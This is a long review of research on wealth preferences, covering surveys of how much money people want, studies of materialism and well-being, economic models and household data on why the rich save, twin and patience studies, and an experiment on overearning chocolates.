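Mill and Simmel also seem to disagree about who is most likely to become a miser. If people come to love money because of the pleasures it has bought them, as Mill thought, it should be those who have spent freely. Simmel thought they come to love it because they have concentrated on getting it, which should make misers of people who have worked for decades and hardly spent anything. Both processes could happen at once, and neither writer compared these two groups.

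None of these philosophers measured how common misers are or tested how they became misers. Mill said that what people ultimately desire is a question of fact, to be answered by "practised self-consciousness and self-observation, assisted by observation of others". But a man who has saved for forty years may not know whether he wants the money, the security or to keep doing what he has always done. Economists can now describe his saving by putting wealth directly into a model of his preferences, and laboratory researchers can test whether tokens become attractive because of what they buy.

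## Surveys of how much wealth people want

When asked how much money they want, many people will think about what they would have to do to get it. A nurse who says that £200,000 would be plenty may only mean that she doesn't want to work weekends for the rest of her life to earn more. To rule this out, researchers have to ask how much people would want if the money took no effort to get.

### A lottery with eight prizes

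The psychologists Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, did this with an imaginary lottery. They asked 7,860 people in 33 countries to picture their "absolutely ideal life" and then to choose one of eight lotteries to enter. The smallest prize was $10,000 and each of the others was ten times the one before, up to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. The chance of winning was the same in every lottery, so nobody had to settle for a small prize because it was easier to get. Someone with truly unlimited wants should therefore always choose $100 billion, as Bain (2022) argues in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*

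"Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants" (2022) reports a survey of how much money people would want in their ideal life. Only a minority in each country chose the largest option, $100 billion, ranging from 8 per cent in China to 39 per cent in Indonesia. In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less.

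Reynolds (2022) notes in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* that few people chose the smallest prizes, a large number chose $1 million or $10 million, and only a few chose $1 billion, but many more chose $100 billion. It seems that most people wanted enough to pay for the life they imagined, while others wanted as much as they could get.

People who chose the top prize tended to be younger, to live in cities and to care more about power, success and independence. Gender, education, social class and political views made little difference. A country's wealth also made little difference, although the link with age was weaker in poorer countries.

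Culture seemed to matter more. The top prize, $100 billion, was more popular in countries where people accept large differences in power and put the group before the individual. Indonesia fits this pattern, as does Britain, which is more individualistic and where fewer than 20 per cent chose the top prize. But China, with the lowest share of all, is a clear exception, as Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022) acknowledges. The United States doesn't fit well either, since researchers usually class it as very individualistic but 32 per cent of Americans chose the top prize.

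Individuals who valued independence were more likely to choose $100 billion, but the choice was also more common in countries that put the group first. Both can be true because a country's average doesn't describe everyone who lives there. An Indonesian who chose the top prize, for example, didn't necessarily do so because she is devoted to her group.

Bain and Bongiorno also asked what people would do with the money. Those who chose $100 billion were more likely than others to say they would use it to help people or solve social problems, though most of them still said they would spend it on themselves. Yet they ranked others' welfare no higher among their values than anyone else did. Bain calls this inconsistent, but a simpler explanation is that someone who wins $100 billion must find other uses for nearly all of it after buying a house, which could easily take up a $1 million prize.

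### Whether ten million dollars is a limit

Someone earning $50,000 a year would need 200 years to earn $10 million. Bath Spa University describes such sums as relatively moderate because they have to last a whole life, but $10 million spread over fifty years is still $200,000 a year, before any interest. The university also says that the richest person's fortune of over $200 billion could give more than two hundred thousand people their ideal lives. That is true if each person needs $1 million, but at $10 million each, the fortune would be enough for only about twenty thousand people.

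A woman who tells a survey she wants $10 million and no more has a satiable goal, but she will almost certainly never reach it. Every pay rise brings her a little closer, so she may work and save exactly as she would if her wants had no limit. Her answer is about what she would do at a level of wealth she has never experienced.

The results are consistent with the economic idea of scarcity, which requires only that people want more than they can have. The world has far less than $10 million for each person. In his later essay *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain quotes a journal editor who told him that very few economists believe in "literal non-satiation". Bain points out that introductory textbooks still teach that human wants are unlimited. He is right that the textbooks should be more careful, but economists would lose very little by dropping the claim.

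It is also puzzling that anyone would turn down the larger prize, since a winner of $100 billion could keep $10 million and give away the rest. Rawls similarly assumed that people could decline wealth they didn't want. Perhaps those who chose less expected trouble, such as kidnappers, begging relatives or spoiled children, or didn't want to seem greedy. Or they may have understood the question as asking how much their ideal life would cost, in which case their answers don't show whether they would accept more. People who simply have no use for great wealth would choose the same lottery as people who expect trouble from it, though only the second group has a reason to avoid it.

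The list of prizes may have influenced the answers too. The two popular sums, $1 million and $10 million, were third and fourth on a list of eight, and people often avoid the ends of a scale, even when the subject is happiness. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* describes a study in which only about 15 per cent of 13,000 people in 49 countries chose the highest possible level of life satisfaction as their ideal. Many of the others may sincerely want to be only fairly happy, or they may be reluctant to choose the last option whatever it is. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations in the case of money by giving some people a list that stops at $100 million and checking whether they choose smaller sums.

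None of this explains away the differences between people. Everyone chose from the same eight prizes, with no effort or risk attached, and some chose a sum ten thousand times larger than others did. This is good evidence that people's stated wants vary enormously, but weaker evidence that three-quarters of them would stop accumulating wealth at some point. Choosing $100 billion also doesn't show that a respondent would give up any of her time to get it.

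### Wants that grow with income

The limit on how much wealth a person wants might also rise as she gets richer. Someone who is content with a small flat may start to want a house once she can afford one. The economist Richard Easterlin found support for this in American surveys from 1975 to 1991, which asked people which of ten goods they owned and which they thought belonged to a good life. The list included a holiday home, a second car, nice clothes and foreign travel. Easterlin concluded that as people's incomes rose, they owned more of the goods but also wanted more, so that on average they always wanted about two more than they had.

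Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalyzed the same surveys. They objected that Easterlin used only selected groups, such as people of a certain age in a certain year, and sometimes used education in place of income even though respondents had reported their incomes. When they included all 11,865 people and used reported incomes, they found that richer people had fewer unfulfilled wants and that about a third of respondents had none.

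This weakens Easterlin's claim, but a list of ten goods can't show that anyone's wants are satisfied. Someone who owned all ten would have no unmet wants on the list, even if he badly wanted a yacht. Bain replies that critics accepted the same list when Easterlin used it, which is a fair complaint about the critics but doesn't fix the problem with the list. Comparing richer people with poorer ones also doesn't show what happens to one person's wants when her own income rises, which was the point of Easterlin's argument.

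Broader questions in the same surveys avoid the problem of the short list. Only about half of the respondents said they wanted a lot of money, and about half said they wanted a job that paid much more than average. The share who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. Bain connects this rise with cuts in public services, which made people rely more on their own money. That is plausible, but many other things changed in America over those years. The rise at least suggests that the desire for wealth is not a fixed part of human nature.

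### How psychologists measure materialism

The amount of wealth a person says she wants doesn't show how much she cares about it. Psychologists try to measure how much people care with questionnaires on materialism, the tendency to treat money and possessions as central to life, success and happiness.

*A Consumer Values Orientation for Materialism and Its Measurement* (Richins and Dawson, 1992) introduced the most widely used questionnaire of materialism. People rate their agreement with eighteen statements on a five-point scale, and their ratings add up to a score from 18 to 90. Some statements are about judging success by possessions, such as admiring people who own expensive cars. Others are about how central possessions are to a person's life, and the rest are about whether owning more would make the person happier. When asked how they would use an unexpected $20,000, people with high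 scores planned to spend about three times as much on themselves as people with low scores.

The materialism questionnaire identifies people who want to own and display things better than it identifies people who want to have money and keep it. Simmel's miser might get a low score, since he buys almost nothing and needn't admire expensive cars. A high score is therefore not the same as a wealth preference, which is a desire to hold wealth beyond what it will buy.

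Kasser and Ryan (1993), in *A Dark Side of the American Dream*, asked students to rate the importance of financial success, self-acceptance, good relationships and helping their community, and compared each student's rating of financial success with their ratings of the other aims. Two students might both rate financial success four out of five, but it ranks last for a student who gives every other aim five and first for one who gives every other aim two. Kasser and Ryan found that students who put financial success ahead of their other aims tended to have lower well-being and worse mental health.

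### Whether materialism makes people unhappy

Many later studies found a similar link. *The Relationship Between Materialism and Personal Well-Being* (Dittmar et al., 2014) combined 753 results from 259 separate samples. For broad questionnaires like Richins and Dawson's, the average correlation between materialism and well-being was −0.19. A correlation of −1 would mean that well-being fell in exact step with materialism, and zero would mean that the two had no such relation. Squaring −0.19 gives about 0.04, so differences in materialism account for roughly 4 per cent of the differences in well-being, and many materialistic people are happy.

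For questions about the importance of money alone, the correlation was weaker still, between −0.08 and −0.11. Wanting money seems to matter less than believing that possessions prove one's success or will bring happiness. Bradshaw and colleagues (2023) reached a compatible result with about 70,000 people in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream*. Caring about wealth, fame and looks had little relation to well-being by itself, but people who valued these more than relationships, personal growth and helping others tended to have lower well-being.

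People's reasons for wanting money may matter as well. *Money and Subjective Well-Being* (Srivastava, Locke and Bartol, 2001) asked business students and entrepreneurs why they wanted it. Some wanted to support a family or feel secure, while others wanted to outdo their neighbours or ease doubts about themselves. Once the researchers controlled for the desire to outdo others and ease self-doubt, the link between valuing money and being unhappy disappeared. Two people who rate money as equally important on a questionnaire can therefore want it for reasons that have very different consequences for them.

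These correlations don't show that materialism causes unhappiness. Unhappy people may turn to money and possessions for comfort, or something else, such as a hard childhood, may cause both. Kasser and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Materialism, Changes in Well-Being*, followed several groups for between six months and twelve years and found that people whose materialism fell tended to become happier. That rules out some explanations, such as a lasting difference in temperament, but a change such as a better marriage could still make people both happier and less materialistic. They also randomly assigned some American teenagers to a short course on spending, saving and sharing. The course reduced their materialism, and among those who had been most materialistic at the start, it also raised self-esteem over the following months. This is better evidence of cause, though the group was small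 and the course may have helped them in other ways.

Evidence also suggests that insecurity leads people to value money more. In a 1995 study, Kasser and other psychologists found that eighteen-year-olds who gave financial success a high priority were more likely to have grown up in poorer neighbourhoods with colder mothers. Parents pass on genes and opinions as well as warmth, so the study can't isolate the effect of the upbringing. But in *Psychological Threat and Extrinsic Goal Striving*, Sheldon and Kasser (2008) made students feel insecure for a few minutes by having them think about their own death or about being out of work, and the students then gave more weight to goals such as wealth. Insecurity may therefore cause both materialism and unhappiness, in which case persuading people to care less about money would address only part of the problem.

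### Income and happiness

Studies disagree about whether money stops making people happier once they have enough. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well‐Being and Income*, found no such limit when they compared rich and poor countries, and rich and poor people within a country. In their data, well-being rose roughly with the logarithm of income, as Bernoulli had assumed for utility, so each doubling of income added about the same amount.

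Matthew Killingsworth found a similar steady rise in 2021, using a phone app that asked people at random moments how they felt. He and Kahneman then worked together to find out why their results differed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), the three reanalysed the reports of 33,391 working Americans and looked separately at the least happy and the happiest people at each income level.

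Among the least happy fifth or so, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. In the middle of the range, it kept rising with the logarithm of income. Among the happiest third or so, it rose faster above $100,000 than below. Kahneman and Deaton's questions separated miserable people from contented ones well, but they could not measure further gains in happiness because most contented people had already given the highest possible answers. The researchers suggested that money relieves some kinds of misery but not others, such as bereavement or depression.

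Median happiness in the study was only about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, at $250,000 than at $15,000. The study compared different people at different incomes, so it doesn't show that an unhappy lawyer would gain nothing from a pay rise. It also measured income, so it doesn't show whether a large sum in the bank makes people happier if they never spend it.

How happy wealth makes people does not show how much of it they want. A father may take a second job to pay for his daughter's operation, knowing that the job will make him miserable.

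### Money against everything else

People can say that money, health and family are all very important without having to choose among them. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) asked people to make such choices. They recruited Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and asked them to rate their lives from 0 to 100 on a long list of "aspects" of well-being. The respondents then chose between small changes from those ratings.

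Suppose a woman rates her financial security at 58 and her standing in the community at 68, and has to choose between raising her security to 62 and raising her standing to 73. She should choose security if four more points of it are worth more to her than five more points of standing. By varying the sizes of the changes over many choices, the researchers could estimate the marginal utility of each aspect, or the value of one more point, compared with the others. For example, someone who can't decide between two more points of security and six more points of standing values a point of security three times as much as a point of standing.

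Benjamin and colleagues' main results cover 126 aspects and come from 574,282 choices by 896 people. The ten highest-ranked aspects all concern family or loved ones. Parents valued a one-point improvement in their children's health about 67 times as much as a one-point improvement in the average aspect. When the researchers used software to group the aspects by wording, financial security ranked third out of fourteen groups.

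| Group of aspects | Value of one point (average aspect = 1) |
|---|---|
| Family health and well-being | 4.17 |
| Love and relationships | 3.60 |
| Financial security | 2.70 |
| Sleep | 1.04 |
| Social justice | 0.24 |
| Social trust | 0.21 |

In a later summary, Benjamin and colleagues write that their respondents most value family, money and health, not necessarily in that order. "Money" here mostly means being secure and free from worry. The researchers chose to ask about ends such as financial security rather than means such as income. A person who values security highly may want only enough savings to survive losing her job. She may also want money mainly for her children's health, which was a separate item on the list.

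Having a higher income than one's neighbours ranked near the bottom, along with other forms of status. People may be embarrassed to admit that they want this, so the researchers also asked which aspects someone might play down to avoid looking bad. Earning more than the neighbours was the most embarrassing. Embarrassment accounted for only 15 per cent of the variation in value between aspects, and correcting for it left the overall order almost the same. But the correction is large at the extremes. The predicted value of the most embarrassing aspect is about one-fifteenth that of the least embarrassing, so status could matter much more than people admit.

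The respondents differed widely in what they valued, but men and women, graduates and non-graduates, and people with high and low incomes gave similar answers on average. How much of an aspect a person already had predicted their answers better. Benjamin and colleagues explain that this relationship helps distinguish differences in opportunity from differences in what people care about. If everyone cared equally about financial security but some had been luckier, those with the least would value another point the most. If everyone had the same opportunities but some cared more about security, those who cared most would have built up the most and would also value another point the most.

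For many aspects of finances and health, the people who had the least placed the highest value on having more. This suggests that how urgently people want financial security depends more on their circumstances than on how much they care about money. But respondents rated their own security, so a man with a million pounds who fears ruin and a man with an overdraft could both give themselves 20 out of 100 and look the same in the data. The sample also had a smaller share of people with high incomes than the country as a whole, so it provides little evidence about those who accumulate the most.

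All of these choices were hypothetical. Benjamin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people overstated how much they would pay for a steak, but were fairly accurate about how much more they would pay for a better one. This gives some support to surveys about small trade-offs, but much less to surveys about choosing between $10 million and $100 billion, because nobody has practice with that choice and no researcher can offer the prizes for real. Two people who both say that $1 million would be enough may also behave differently, one saving a third of every paycheck and the other spending it all, and only a record of what they own would show the difference.

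## What household records show about who accumulates

People who say that a certain sum would be enough don't always stop when they have it. *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (Carroll, 2000) quotes a historian's account of the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson. Both promised themselves that they would retire once they had made a certain fortune, and both kept going.

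Very rich households generally keep adding to their wealth. *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* (2025) cites an estimate that the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households have raised their saving from about 43 per cent of disposable income to over 54 per cent since the 1980s, while everyone else's saving rate has fallen. Economists have to explain why richer households save a larger fraction of their income. A surgeon who earns ten times as much as a hospital porter could save the same fraction as he does, which would be ten times as many dollars, and still spend ten times as much at every age.

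Carroll argued that the richest households hold more wealth than can be explained by saving for their own or their heirs' future spending. He relied mainly on four rounds of the US Survey of Consumer Finances between 1983 and 1995, which asked households what they owned. Each round included only a few hundred very wealthy households, so he also drew on a study of estate tax returns and on what rich people have said about themselves.

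### Saving to spend later

In the life-cycle model, the standard theory of saving, people save while they work and spend their savings after they retire. The economists Hubbard, Skinner and Zeldes added realistic uncertainty to the model in 1994 and got roughly the right figure for the average wealth of American households. Carroll found that the model gave the typical household too much wealth and the richest 1 per cent far too little, and that these two errors cancelled out in the average. He then made the people in the model so patient that they cared as much about spending at eighty as about spending today, but the richest of them still had much less wealth than the richest real households.

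Someone who wants to spend everything before she dies, but doesn't know when that will be, can buy an annuity, which pays her an income for life in return for a lump sum. Carroll counted state pensions and home values along with annuities, and found that the average household over 65 held about 55 per cent of its wealth in these forms. For the richest 1 per cent, the figure was 10 per cent.

He didn't think this settled the matter. People who expect to live a long time are the most eager to buy annuities, so insurers may charge too much for everyone else, and an annuity doesn't help with a sudden large bill. But even if nobody could buy an annuity, the life-cycle model implies that rich people should be running down their wealth quickly by about age 80. In the surveys, the wealth of the richest 1 per cent stopped growing or grew more slowly after 65, but it did not noticeably fall.

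Comparisons of this kind can make old people look thriftier than they are, because the rich live longer. *Why do the Elderly Save?* (De Nardi, French and Jones, 2009) tracks single retired Americans who were about 74 in 1996. Their median wealth was $60,000 that year, and the median among those still alive in 2006 was $44,000, which looks like a loss of $16,000. But the survivors had started with a median of $84,000, so their median actually fell by $40,000. Carroll pooled separate surveys instead of following the same people until they died, so he may have overstated how well the rich preserve their wealth.

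### Saving for illness

Old people may also keep their savings because they fear they will need them later. De Nardi and colleagues used records up to 2006 for 3,259 single retired Americans who were 70 or older in 1994. They estimated that average out-of-pocket medical spending rises from $1,100 a year at 75 to $9,200 at 95. Much of the cost at very old ages is for nursing homes. At 95, someone in the bottom fifth by income can expect to pay $1,700 a year, because the government covers most of the bill, while someone in the top fifth can expect to pay $15,800.

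To find out how much medical bills affect retirees' saving, they built a model of that saving and then removed the bills from it. With the bills, the median wealth of the top fifth fell from $170,000 at age 74 to $130,000 at 84. Without them, it fell to $60,000 by the same age. Fear of medical costs therefore explains much of the wealth these retirees keep, and it is a less sinister explanation than Simmel's for why people become reluctant to part with money as they age.

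Public insurance reduced the need to save, even for people who would probably never use it. In a model by De Nardi and colleagues, cutting the government's guaranteed minimum standard of living by a fifth raised the median wealth of 90-year-olds in the top income group from $100,000 to $120,000. Two equally cautious widows may therefore hold different amounts of wealth if they live under different welfare systems.

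But the people in this study were not very rich. Median wealth never exceeded $200,000 even in the top income group, and the researchers said they had too few "super-rich" people to measure how much this group cares about leaving money behind. Saving for nursing home bills can't explain a fortune in the billions. When press reports put Bill Gates's wealth at $40 billion, Carroll calculated that at a return of 10 per cent a year, Gates would have to spend over $10 million a day to stop it growing.

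The fear of losing a salary or earning a poor return also matters less as a person gets richer. *A Theory of Saving under Risk Preference Dynamics* points out that if people's attitudes to risk stay the same, saving for emergencies can weaken so much that the very rich spend more than their income. In practice, the top 1 per cent spend less than their income.

### Saving for heirs

Some fortunes last for generations. At least eleven households on the 1995 *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans included descendants of Pierre du Pont, who died in 1817. But a large inheritance doesn't show that the parents saved in order to leave it, since any money people still have when they die goes to someone else.

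In the 1992 Survey of Consumer Finances, only 4 per cent of the richest 1 per cent listed leaving an inheritance among their five most important reasons for saving. Eight wealthy people also discussed saving for three hours in a group that helped researchers design the 1995 survey questions, and none of them gave it as a reason. Eight people are too few to prove much, and parents may not think of their children when asked about "saving". Still, Carroll would have expected more wealthy people to mention heirs if heirs were their main reason for saving.

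What people do is better evidence. If parents save because they care how well off their children will be, they should leave more to a poorer child than to a richer one, but a study that Carroll cites found roughly equal bequests in about 80 per cent of cases. Rich people without children should also have little reason to die rich, but Carroll calculated from tax returns for Americans who died in 1982 that those without children left almost exactly as much, on average, as those with children. In the surveys, hardly any wealthy, childless old people said they spent more than their income.

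Only about a tenth of elderly couples are childless, so these comparisons rest on few people. A childless widow may also have nobody to look after her without pay, which gives her more reason than a mother of four to save for a nursing home. Saving for care could explain much of what someone with $200,000 has put away, but hardly any of a $200 million fortune.

The timing of gifts is harder to reconcile with concern for heirs. Kaplow (2009), in *Utility from Accumulation*, notes that rich Americans could often reduce their estate tax by giving money away while alive, but do so much less than one would expect. Their children would probably benefit more from earlier gifts too, since money for a first home is more useful at thirty than at sixty. Donors to charity also lose an income tax deduction if they wait until they die. Some people may avoid thinking about death, but Kaplow doubts that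 this explains why rich people with elaborate estate plans wait. Someone who likes having the money, however, has an obvious reason to keep it until death.

### A preference for holding wealth

Carroll concluded that the simplest explanation was a preference for wealth. He called his model "capitalist spirit", after Max Weber's account of the pursuit of wealth for its own sake. *The spirit of capitalism and savings behavior* uses a similar model to explain why households with and without children save so similarly.

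In Carroll's model, a person divides her lifetime resources, W, between what she spends, c, and what she keeps, w. Her utility is u(c) + v(w), so she values both what she spends and what she keeps. Each additional dollar adds less utility than the last in either use, but the decline is faster for spending.

Suppose that another unit of spending is worth 1/c² to her and another unit of kept wealth is worth 1/(w + 100), where c is her spending and w is her kept wealth. Doubling her spending from 10 to 20 cuts the value of another unit of spending from 0.01 to 0.0025, while doubling her kept wealth from 10 to 20 cuts the value of another unit of kept wealth only from about 0.0091 to 0.0083.

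She does best by spending until the two values are equal, which happens when c² = w + 100. Since w is whatever she doesn't spend, c = (−1 + √(1 + 4(W + 100)))/2. If the formula gives more than she has, she spends everything. The table shows the result for four people with the same preferences.

| Resources | Spends | Keeps | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 30 | 10.9 | 19.1 | 64% |
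| 100 | 13.7 | 86.3 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 32.7 | 967.3 | 97% |

People with exactly the same attitude to wealth can behave very differently if one has more than the other. The person with 10 units has nothing left at the end, while the person with 1,000 units keeps nearly everything, but each would act like the other if the two swapped fortunes. Their neighbours might still think that she doesn't care about wealth and that he is greedy. We can't tell that a spender values wealth less than a saver does unless we know how much each of them has.

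The person with 1,000 units doesn't have to be obsessed with money either. The first unit anyone keeps is worth only 0.01, the same as one more unit of spending to someone who already spends 10. A mild liking for wealth is enough, if it fades more slowly than the pleasure of another meal or holiday. Carroll thought that remarks by rich people supported this. The oil tycoon H. L. Hunt, then the richest man in the world, said that for practical purposes a man with $200,000 a year was as well off as he was.

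Carroll's "spending" covers only things that don't last, such as meals and travel. Paintings, estates and sports teams count as assets because their owners can sell them. A man who fills his house with Old Masters therefore counts as saving, though he may get much more enjoyment from his wealth than Simmel's miser does.

### When the rich consume a vanishing share

Carroll chose his formulas partly because they are easy to solve. Ma and Toda (2025), in *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption*, worked out a more general case in which people live for many years with uncertain incomes and investment returns. They assumed that, at consumption c and wealth w, another unit of consumption is worth c^(−γ) and another unit of wealth ψw^(−δ). Here ψ sets the strength of the wealth preference, while γ and δ set how quickly the two values fall as c and w rise.

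If δ is smaller than γ, the value of wealth falls more slowly, and the share of wealth a person consumes approaches zero as she gets richer. Her consumption still rises, but only in proportion to w^(δ/γ). In Carroll's example, γ is 2 and δ is 1, so consumption eventually rises with the square root of wealth. Someone with 100,000 units would spend about 316, slightly less than ten times as much as the person with 1,000.

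If δ equals γ, rich people spend a steady share of their wealth, but a smaller share than they would without the wealth preference. For example, if the two values in Carroll's model were 1/c² and 9/w², a person would keep three-quarters of her wealth, whether she had 10 units or 10 million. If δ is larger than γ, very rich people spend the same share as they would if they didn't care about wealth.

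These results hold for any value of ψ, except under some unusual conditions where even people with no wealth preference would consume a vanishing share. Someone who cares intensely about their first million will therefore spend their hundredth like anyone else if the feeling fades quickly enough. Even a weak preference for wealth will lead someone to keep nearly all of their hundredth million if the preference barely fades as they get richer.

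Ma and Toda also compared their model with American data. They set γ at 1 and chose a δ of about 0.41, based on how much more concentrated wealth is than consumption among the rich. With these values, someone with ten times as much wealth eventually consumes only about 2.6 times as much. People at the threshold of the top 5 per cent by wealth saved 18 per cent of their income, compared with 28 per cent at the top 1 per cent threshold and 53 per cent at the top 0.1 per cent threshold. Without a wealth preference, the richest people in the model spent more than their income.

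This is a better match than the standard model gives, although the top 1 per cent in the model still save less, and own a smaller share of all wealth, than the real top 1 per cent. It is also a weaker test than it may seem, because Ma and Toda used data about the rich to choose some of the numbers.

The same two economists had earlier tried to explain why the rich save so much without assuming a preference for wealth. *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich* (2020) objects that putting wealth in the utility function adds parameters that a modeller can set more or less freely. It shows that ordinary preferences can also produce high saving when investments are risky. Losing a salary matters little to a billionaire, but if all his money is in one company, his possible losses grow with his fortune, so he may never feel safe. In the later paper, Ma and Toda cite researchers who think the risks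 would have to be implausibly large for this explanation to work.

Ma and Toda also proved that, in a model where everyone has the same chance of dying each year, a person who enjoys holding wealth and one who cares only about what he leaves at death can make identical choices. If that chance is 2.5 per cent, the second person has to care 39 times as much about leaving a given sum as the first cares about holding it for a year, because he is 39 times as likely to survive the year as to die. We therefore could not distinguish them by how much they save. Knowing whether they have anyone to leave the money to would help, and Ma and Toda mention a study in which the apparent desire to leave money was about as strong in households without children as in households with them.

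### Naming the behaviour or explaining it

Putting wealth into a person's utility function may only describe what he does without explaining it, as putting in stamps would for a stamp collector. The economist Joan Robinson complained that utility theory was circular in this way, since an economist can always claim that whatever a person did gave him the most utility. Carroll agreed that anyone who changes a utility function to fit certain facts should be able to defend the change on other grounds.

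His defence was that most motives people attribute to the rich would affect their saving in the same way. Hunt called money a way of keeping score in a game. The railway magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt warned that anyone who gives away his surplus money gives away control. Others want to be richer than their rivals, or to build a fortune large enough to endow a university. People with any of these motives will keep accumulating wealth after they run out of things to buy, so u(c) + v(w) describes them all.

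That is a good reason to use the formula to predict how much people save, but the formula doesn't explain why they save. The motives also differ in what would satisfy them. If every rich person lost half his fortune, a man who cared only about his rank would lose nothing he wanted, but the man planning a university would have to build a smaller one. Vanderbilt might have given up his money if he could have kept the control it gave him. Kaplow points out that rich donors often give through trusts and private foundations, which let them keep some say over the money or at least feel that they still own some of it. A person values wealth for its own sake only if he would want it even if it brought no power, rank or university.

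The model makes some predictions that Carroll didn't design it to match. Suppose the people in his example leave whatever they don't spend to their heirs, and care about how much is left after tax. With no tax, someone with 15 units would leave about 4.8. With a 40 per cent tax, he would leave about 2 before tax, and with an 80 per cent tax he would spend everything. Someone with 1,000 units would leave about 966 before tax at the 40 per cent rate and 962 at the 80 per cent rate. If very rich people responded to a higher estate tax by spending most of their fortunes, that would be strong evidence against the model.

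Kaplow suspects that some people enjoy having wealth more than others. Those who enjoy it most will save more and probably work harder, so they should be more common among the rich than in the general population. In Carroll's example, by contrast, rich people want the same things as everyone else but can afford to act on it. Both explanations could be true, but researchers can't tell how much each contributes from a survey of what people own at one moment. They need to compare people who started in similar circumstances.

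### Saving in twins

In *The Origins of Savings Behavior*, Cronqvist and Siegel (2012) investigated why siblings who grew up in the same house may save very differently. They used records of 14,930 Swedish twins, 4,482 identical and 10,448 fraternal. Sweden taxed wealth until 2007, so its tax authorities had details of what people owned. Cronqvist and Siegel divided the change in each twin's net worth from the end of 2002 to the end of 2006 by the twin's disposable income over those years. They left out changes in home values and adjusted for differences in social background and investments.

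The saving rates of identical twins had a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.16 for fraternal twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, the saving rates of identical twins must be more alike because they also share the other half of those genes. Doubling the difference between the two correlations therefore estimates how much of the variation in saving comes from genes. The result is 0.34, close to the 33 per cent that Cronqvist and Siegel attributed to genes using a fuller statistical model.

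Upbringing explained about 30 per cent of the variation in saving at around age 30 but none from around 40, so it had no detectable lasting effect. A father who teaches his daughter to put aside part of her pocket money may therefore influence how she saves in her twenties but not in her fifties. The rest of the variation, about two-thirds among older people, came from things twins don't share, such as an illness, a divorce or a lucky investment, and presumably from errors in measuring their saving.

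Parents and teachers may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, which would make genes look more important than they are. Cronqvist and Siegel got similar results for twins who grew up apart or were rarely in touch, so similar treatment is probably not the main explanation. The estimate applies only to differences among Swedes with positive net worth in those four years. It doesn't mean that a third of a person's savings come from their genes, or that the figure would be the same in a country where most people have nothing left to save.

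The genetic influences on saving overlapped with those on smoking and body weight, which Cronqvist and Siegel took as a sign that part of what people inherit is patience and self-control. The genetic influence on saving therefore doesn't show that anyone inherits a love of money. Someone who finds it easy to refuse a cigarette may also find it easy not to buy a new car, even if she cares about wealth no more than her twin does.

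### Patience and wealth in Denmark

Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, measured patience directly. They invited 27,613 Danes born between 1973 and 1983 to an online experiment with real money, and used the results of the 3,620 who completed it. In each round, participants had ten blocks of 100 points and chose how many to receive in eight weeks and how many to leave for another eight weeks with interest. Depending on the round, each block left grew to between 105 and 125 points. The researchers considered participants who left more blocks to be more patient.

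In Danish government records from 2001 to 2015, the most patient third of participants ranked on average six or seven percentiles higher in wealth than the least patient third, a gap small enough that many impatient people were still richer than many patient ones. In middle age, the most patient third had about 215,000 kroner (roughly $33,000) more than the least patient third, or about half the median person's wealth. Patience predicted a person's wealth rank about as well as education did and about half as well as parents' wealth did.

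Epper and colleagues tested whether patient people tend to be wealthier only because they stay at school longer or have richer parents. When they controlled for 70 such factors, including income, school grades and parents' wealth, about three-quarters of the association between patience and wealth remained. After controlling for patience and the same factors, they found no clear link between wealth and generosity, which they measured in another part of the experiment.

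Wealth could also make people patient, since waiting for money is easier when the rent is already paid. The researchers checked this with an older survey of 2,548 people born between 1952 and 1955, who had answered a question about patience when they were 18 to 21. Those who gave more patient answers were wealthier some thirty years later. This makes it less likely that wealth produced the patience, though growing up in a secure home could have produced both.

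Among people with very little wealth, patience made almost no difference to how much they had. Epper and colleagues attribute this to limits on borrowing. An impatient person with no savings would like to borrow and spend more, but if no bank will lend to him, he ends up with the same wealth as a slightly more patient neighbour. As in Carroll's example, an outsider could not tell from their bank balances that one was more patient.

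In the life-cycle model, a patient woman spends less than an impatient one when she is young and more when she is old. She still wants wealth for what it will buy, so her patience is different from a preference for wealth itself. Patience may be enough to explain why one Dane has half a year's salary more in the bank than another, but Carroll's simulations suggest that even extreme patience would not produce the fortunes of the richest 1 per cent. The participants were only in their thirties and early forties in 2015, so it is too early to know which of them will spend their savings in old age and which will keep adding to them.

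## Experiments on people, animals and language models

A household that keeps saving may have a use for the money that no record shows. In an experiment, researchers can remove those uses and see whether anyone keeps accumulating. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues did this with chocolate in *Overearning* (2013).

### Chocolates to leave behind

Each participant spent five minutes at a computer listening to pleasant music. They could press a key to interrupt the music with a burst of harsh noise, and after enough bursts they earned a chocolate. They could eat their chocolates in the next five minutes, but they knew from the start that they couldn't take any with them.

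People who could earn chocolates quickly expected to eat 3.75 of them on average, but they earned 10.74 and ate fewer than half. They put up with enough noise to earn about seven more than they expected to eat, when one or two extra would have been a sensible reserve in case they were hungrier than expected.

Other participants needed many more bursts of noise to earn each chocolate, but they did about the same amount of work as those who earned quickly. If people worked until they had enough, the fast earners would have stopped much sooner. Hsee and his colleagues concluded that people work until they feel tired, and they called this "mindless accumulation".

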